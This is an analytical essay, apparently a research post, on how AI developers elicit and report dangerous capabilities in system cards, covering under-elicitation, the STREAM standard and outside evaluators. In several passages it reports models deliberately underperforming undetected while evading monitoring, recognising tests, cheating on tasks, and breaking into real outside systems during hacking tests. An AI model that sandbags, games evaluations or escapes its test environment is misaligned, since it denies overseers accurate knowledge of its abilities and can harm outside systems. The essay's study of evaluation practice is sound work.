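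The argument is attractive because it would remove one cause of poor elicitation, but it works only if elicitation is good. As with Anthropic's scaling buffer, a score that is too low uses up part of the margin before the next model arrives. The argument also assumes that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous ability before the ability itself, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* identifies as the second premise of many safety cases. Particular skills can improve faster than models do on average, as Anthropic's Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview showed. A company that relies on continuity should therefore state how often it tests and how large its buffer is. DeepMind once aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, but Epoch AI noted in 2025 that DeepMind's updated framework seemed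 to lack such figures.

Some tests are too expensive for outsiders to run. OpenAI asked outside experts to review its worst-case training of gpt-oss over several weeks, but not to repeat it, because few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the necessary equipment and skills. This justifies choosing a review, but it makes the developer's own elicitation more important, since nobody else is likely to correct it. Laboratory trials are also slow and costly. Epoch suggested running them at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, since a trial for each new model might be too expensive.

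Many of the improvements critics ask for are cheap by comparison. In the RNA design task for Mythos 5.1, the model had a budget of one million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50, while the people it competed against had up to two or three hours each. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 verdict put the wage for such work at about $150 to $250 an hour and estimated that the people had received two to ten times the model's resources. The ratio would be 6 to 15 if only wages and tokens were counted, but the model also had a specialised processor. The reviewers suspected under-elicitation but couldn't be sure without seeing how the score changed with a larger budget. Ten times as many tokens would cost about $500 per run, a small amount for a company deciding whether its model could help develop new weapons.

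Fuller tests can also be dangerous, because testers remove safeguards and give a capable model tools and many hours to work. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic traced its four cases to a configuration error that left tests built by one partner connected to the internet.

Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and OpenAI promised to give its testers recommended security controls. These measures are reasonable, though small testers may struggle to afford them. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its incidents, so the incidents are a reason to make test environments safer, not to weaken elicitation. If isolation deprives a model of tools that an attacker would have, the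 company should say so and treat the score as less reassuring.

Even if a company did not run a better test because of its cost, the weaker test's result is no more reliable. A company that can't afford adequate elicitation should therefore report that it doesn't know what its model can do.

### Whether the tests matter

A broader defence is that the disputed verdicts have caused no visible harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and no publicly known misuse of a model has come close to that scale. But the absence of such a rare disaster is weak evidence either way, because even if the chance of one were 10% a year, there would be an 81% chance of two years passing without one. Since mid-2025 the leading companies have also put safeguards on their most capable models, and these may have prevented misuse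 that a wrong verdict would have allowed.

Some people outside the companies think the scores themselves mean little. A commenter on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that current tests, unlike real work, don't require a model to remember much over a long project or to learn as it goes. On this view, even a high score would not show that a model was dangerous, so Anthropic's very high thresholds were reasonably defensible and under-elicitation mattered much less.

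The commenter may be right about high scores, because a model can pass a test that leaves out the hardest parts of the real task and still be harmless. But a developer that cites the test as evidence of safety needs the model to clearly fail it. The commenter also couldn't understand why Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe, since the argument should apply to both. Another reader of the post thought elicitation mattered a great deal in practice, and reported that they were disclosing previously unknown security flaws that Sonnet 4 had found.

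Stein-Perlman himself wrote under his own post in June 2025, "Maybe dangerous capability evals don't really matter." He didn't expect companies' results to have much effect on their safeguards or their decisions to train and release models. Two months later he added that misuse through a company's own service was a relatively small problem, partly because attackers could use models with weaker safeguards or ones that anyone can download. He thought almost all the risk came from future, more powerful models. He still considered current practice worth studying because it indicates whether companies are honest and on track to handle harder problems.

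His doubt about the effect on decisions looks less justified after August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work with Astra based on a few days of tests and expert assessments. It could do this because its tests had revealed the model's hacking ability. If weaker elicitation had produced a low score, OpenAI would have had much less reason to pause.

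## How reporting on elicitation changed from 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, readers of OpenAI's o1-preview card could not tell what score on a laboratory test would have worried the company. Two years later, OpenAI included warning scores in its card for GPT-6 Astra and explained how it had chosen them. That is the clearest improvement in OpenAI's reporting. Most other changes were smaller, and some made the reporting worse.

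### Three years of OpenAI cards

| | o1-preview, September 2024 | o3, April 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version tested | Near-final and final versions | Intermediate checkpoints and launch candidates | Hacking scores in a companion post reflect special access, not the public default |
| Helpful-only version | A version without safety training | Yes | Yes, on several biology tests |
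| Tools and scaffold | Unclear whether the model could search the web in biology tests | Linux machine with hacking tools; a browser for one version in biology | Given for individual tests, such as Python and web search |
| Attempts and runs | 32 answers per biology question, 12 attempts per hacking challenge | 12 attempts per hacking challenge, 30 runs per setting on the harder network | 16 tries per simulated network in the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, seven months earlier |
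| Human baseline | None for the three laboratory tests | Median and consensus of 19 scientists on one test, 80th-percentile expert on another | 80th-percentile expert on questions about failed experiments |
| Warning score | None for the laboratory tests | None | Yes, for individual biology tests |
| Result that would change the verdict | Not stated | Not stated | Partly, through the warning scores |
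| Outside testers named | METR, with dates | METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, US and UK institutes | UK AISI and Apollo Research on alignment, Gray Swan on attacks through malicious instructions |

OpenAI already had "indicative thresholds" when it assessed o3, but it did not publish them, so critics could only argue about whether a score looked high. OpenAI published its thresholds for Astra, so critics can now argue about whether it set them at the right level. They still can't determine OpenAI's conclusion from the scores, because OpenAI judges all the evidence together.

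In its November 2026 card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI also sorted its biology tests by purpose. It used some for the High verdict and others for the Critical verdict, and called a third group "informational". Stein-Perlman had complained in 2025 that he could not tell which tests Anthropic's verdict on Claude 4 depended on, and the GPT-6.2 card shows this for OpenAI's verdicts. The assessment of dangerous capabilities is easier to find, too. In the Astra card, OpenAI had put it on page 71, after sections on health advice and factual errors. In the GPT-6.2 card, the biology section runs from page 7 to page 22 (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). There, OpenAI gives the size and origin of at least one new exploratory test, in which the model had to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics.

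In its GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves showing how performance changes with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does. Readers can see from a curve whether the score was still rising at the highest setting. A month later, OpenAI wrote in an update that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". But testing at maximum effort does not establish an upper bound, because more attempts or a better scaffold could still raise the score.

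Comparing test settings also doesn't show whether a model deliberately underperformed. OpenAI reported in the Astra card that the model could do so in tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. The company stressed that such findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported more signs that the model recognised tests, as Mowshowitz noted. These findings weaken OpenAI's own conclusions that its models lack particular capabilities.

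OpenAI now dates its corrections. In the change log for the Astra card, it reports that six days after release it added to the limitations of its alignment tests and removed a comparison chart that it thought might confuse readers. Nineteen days after release, it corrected health scores that a misconfiguration had distorted. Readers of the o1 card got nothing similar when they learned that many of its scores came from an earlier checkpoint. But a dated correction helps only readers who return to the card, and many will have read it in the first week.

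OpenAI also warns that its scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores at launch. Anyone who uses scores from successive cards to measure progress may therefore be comparing different versions of the same model.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's reporting did not improve as steadily as OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind's is harder to follow from year to year.

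| Model | What the developer disclosed | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | Probable "substantial" under-elicitation; a forecast of how far better elicitation might raise results | How much better the model would have done |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Thresholds for individual biology tests; human scores on virology | Which tests decided the verdict; scores on three simulated networks |
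| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Use of an earlier helpful-only version; a token budget; experts' individual ratings | How the score would change with a larger budget |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Number of trials; lack of internet access; method of combining runs on RE-Bench | Human scores in biology; the score that would indicate the critical level in hacking |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | That the model had passed the alert threshold for hacking and had additional tests | How much uplift the critical level requires |

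In its 2024 report, Anthropic wrote little about biology but described its elicitation with unusual candor. A year later, the company published many more tests, but they did not make its conclusion easier to check.

The Mythos 5.1 card made suspected under-elicitation easier to investigate than the Claude Opus 4 card did. Anthropic published a token budget for Mythos 5.1, which outside reviewers could point to as a possible cause. It gave no comparable detail for Claude Opus 4's results on the simulated networks.

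Google DeepMind published useful details about its runs in 2025, but it did not make clear in either year how far its models were from the critical level in hacking.

### The STREAM standard

Comparisons like these depend on who chooses the questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a fixed set. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". It covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology but not red-teaming or trials with human participants. The standard draws heavily on a checklist developed in 2024 by Luca Righetti, one of its authors, who had criticised the o1-preview tests. Other authors work at METR and SecureBio. The team revised the standard after 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies commented on it.

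The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's results, comparisons with people, and the interpretation of results. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting its minimum and nothing otherwise. These are the three criteria on elicitation:

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
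| Version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was the released one, and how much of its safeguards it had | If the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their ability differs |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard they tried, or why they did not; the effect of refusals where relevant |
| Methods | How the developer prompted the model and sampled its answers; tools and scaffold | A detailed account, including limits on tokens or time and, if possible, example prompts |

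Other criteria cover how a developer rules out a dangerous ability. The developer should state which scores would indicate that the ability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. It should also say what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they had any notable disagreements. Righetti would have had to guess much less about the o1-preview card if OpenAI had followed these criteria.

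McCaslin and colleagues also respond to the argument that secrecy justifies withholding details. They allow a developer to leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party vouches for them in the report.

McCaslin and colleagues emphasise that STREAM grades how tests are reported, not the tests themselves. A good score means that critics have the information they need to find a weak test. A company could give the model one attempt and no tools, say so in full, and earn full credit for describing its methods. The criterion on versions is especially easy to satisfy, since it requires only a brief qualitative description of the difference. In a footnote about Mythos 5, Anthropic said only that it expected an earlier helpful-only version to have broadly similar abilities, which would probably pass.

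### What the standard's authors found

Three of those authors, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Righetti, then applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly for being among the most detailed available. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that at least one report met 16 of 23 criteria wholly or partly, but no report came close to that for any single test. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, and 8 of 22 on its long-form biology questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

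None of the companies met the remaining seven criteria. No report contained an example question, a full account of elicitation or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. An outsider most needs the last two to judge whether a developer was right to rule out a capability. All three companies gave some basic information about elicitation, but not enough for a reader to tell whether more effort might have changed the result.

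The best example concerns the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and o1 both scored 59%. On SecureBio's recommended version, which requires the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had hidden a real improvement, perhaps because models had already reached its ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 card, so OpenAI had not ignored it. But OpenAI had not discussed how the format might affect the result, although it had clearly explained a similar choice for ProtocolQA.

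A second example affects Google DeepMind's verdict. The company had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, in a chart that seemed to show steady progress. The three researchers added published expert scores to the chart and found that the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others, so it did not clearly fall short on any of them. The comparison is imperfect, because the virology experts had taken the harder version of the test.

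The counts deserve less weight than the examples. The researchers applied their own standard to reports published before it existed, and they counted every criterion equally, even though a missing description of how graders were recruited matters less than a missing token budget. To make the assessment fairer, two people graded most of the tests independently, and the companies had a chance to object before the results were final.

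### OpenAI's advice to outside testers

Nine months after STREAM appeared, OpenAI published a similar list for outside testers in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). OpenAI asks them to report the scaffold (which it calls the harness), the tools, the safeguards, the number of attempts, the token budget, the cost and the checks for refusals and cheating. Where success is easy to verify, it also asks for the expected cost per success.

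OpenAI took a position close to the critics' own, writing that "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure" when a tester makes claims about capability. It cited its own tests, in which GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when the scaffold used compaction. It also cited UK AISI, which improved performance on its simulated networks by up to 59% by raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, and OpenAI advised testers to describe such results as lower bounds. By that rule, OpenAI's own use of "upper bound" in August 2026 was poor wording.

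The advice also covers scores that are too high. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR excluded successes that came from cheating. OpenAI also recommended checking for deliberate failure. Apollo Research had tested for this by leading GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But it showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the control condition. The result is reassuring about whether GPT-5.5 fails deliberately, but much less reassuring about how a model that recognises tests this often might behave later.

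OpenAI asks outside testers to run its models at least once in Codex, its own agent software. This is a sensible minimum, but testing only in Codex would be a mistake, since METR once measured a much longer time horizon with its own scaffold than with Codex.

The playbook applies to outside evaluators, who produce a small part of the evidence in system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations from 75 cards and finds that developers ran 68% of them internally. Readers would benefit far more if OpenAI applied the same list to every capability test in its own cards.

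### Longer cards and missing ones

System cards have become very long. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered about 476,000 words from 22 system and model cards and their supporting pages. It reports that the average system card has about 30,700 words and that Anthropic's are the longest on average. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index from the same project, gives 28,000 words for the Astra card, OpenAI's longest in the collection. That is below the average, so some of Anthropic's must be far longer. The average across all 22 documents is under 22,000 words, so some of the model cards must be quite short.

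These figures are a poor basis for ranking developers' elicitation. Much of a long card is about other things. Astra's, for example, has 70 pages before its capability assessment. The details that matter most for elicitation, such as the number of attempts, the token limit and the version tested, can fit in two sentences, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. Longer cards don't necessarily make models easier to compare, either. Campsie and colleagues found that companies often run different tests, or run the same test with different scaffolds, subsets of tasks or levels of reasoning effort.

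Length can still reveal a change within one company. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's biology section for o3 was shorter than the one for o1, and the o3 section gave less evidence. It is harder to say whether OpenAI's description of elicitation also got worse, because STREAM graded o3 but not o1.

When Reed, McCaslin and Righetti chose their three reports, other developers had released flagship models without a report or with too little about biology to grade. By September 2026, the index included cards from xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, three developers for which Epoch had found no published biology evaluations in 2025. Campsie and colleagues describe the August 2026 card for Grok 4.6 as the first extensive one for any of xAI's Grok models. These cards are progress, but a company can publish one without testing for dangerous abilities, and the index doesn't establish that these three companies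 ran such tests.

Outside results are also sometimes published only after a model's release. SecureBio gave OpenAI its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the release on 17 November 2026, early enough for OpenAI to use it in its decision, but did not publish its findings until 2 December.

### Whether criticism caused the changes

The best evidence of influence comes from testers who worked directly with a developer, because the developers acknowledged using their work, so nobody has to infer the influence from the dates. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss, and Google said it had used METR's methodology when it corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro's RE-Bench score.

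In a more recent example, refusals spoiled some of SecureBio's April 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By the time of its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio had a "railfree" variant of the newer model, and it later received one for GPT-6.2 Astra. These variants fixed the problem, though SecureBio does not say that it received them because of its difficulties in April. In October, SecureBio found that an early GPT-6.2 variant with biological filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After the interim report, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. The order of events is strong evidence that SecureBio's finding caused this change, although the change was to a safeguard and not to elicitation.

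The effect of public critics is harder to trace. OpenAI added expert scores and open-ended questions to its biology tests in December 2024, soon after Righetti criticized the tests for lacking them. But OpenAI may have started this work before he wrote, since it had to recruit 19 scientists to take one of the tests. In 2025, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, and Reed, McCaslin and Righetti suggested that it publish its indicative thresholds. Warning scores then appeared in the Astra card. The criticism may have prompted these changes, or OpenAI may have decided on its own that unexplained verdicts were becoming hard to defend.

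The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for documented responses to outside evaluations across the industry. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluation reports between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. For 154 (86%) of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

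This is a poor record, but companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings with no documented response, because that category includes problems fixed quietly or without crediting the tester. The repaired GPT-6.2 variant shows how this can happen, since the public account of the tester's role comes from SecureBio. The study also measures changes to a model, its safeguards or access to it, so a company that started reporting its token budgets because of a critic might not count. The study mainly suggests that traceable responses are rare even when an outsider has found a hazard, so the lack of a credit to Righetti or Stein-Perlman is little evidence either way about whether their criticism affected system cards.

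Saturated tests probably explain more of the change at OpenAI than public criticism does. Once the company treated its models as High in biology, high scores on the older tests no longer cast doubt on that classification, so it could publish them without explaining them away. It also needed new tests for the Critical threshold, and a warning score is easier to set when designing a test than to justify after seeing the model's results. Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI still had to choose to publish the scores.

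New laws better explain why system cards exist than what developers say in them about elicitation. OpenAI was clearly taking Californian and European rules into account by May 2026, when it published its governance framework. But the expert scores of December 2024 came before either set of rules was in force, and a general duty to report on risk would not explain why a company switched from single scores to curves.

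Competition can both discourage and encourage disclosure about elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write their reports on aggressive commercial schedules, which may help explain a thin section like the one for o3. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their best elicitation methods secret. But a company that sells agents doesn't want outside testers to make them look weak by running them in a poor scaffold. OpenAI's advice to use Codex serves safety and sales equally well, so the company would have had reason to give it even if no critic had complained about a system card.
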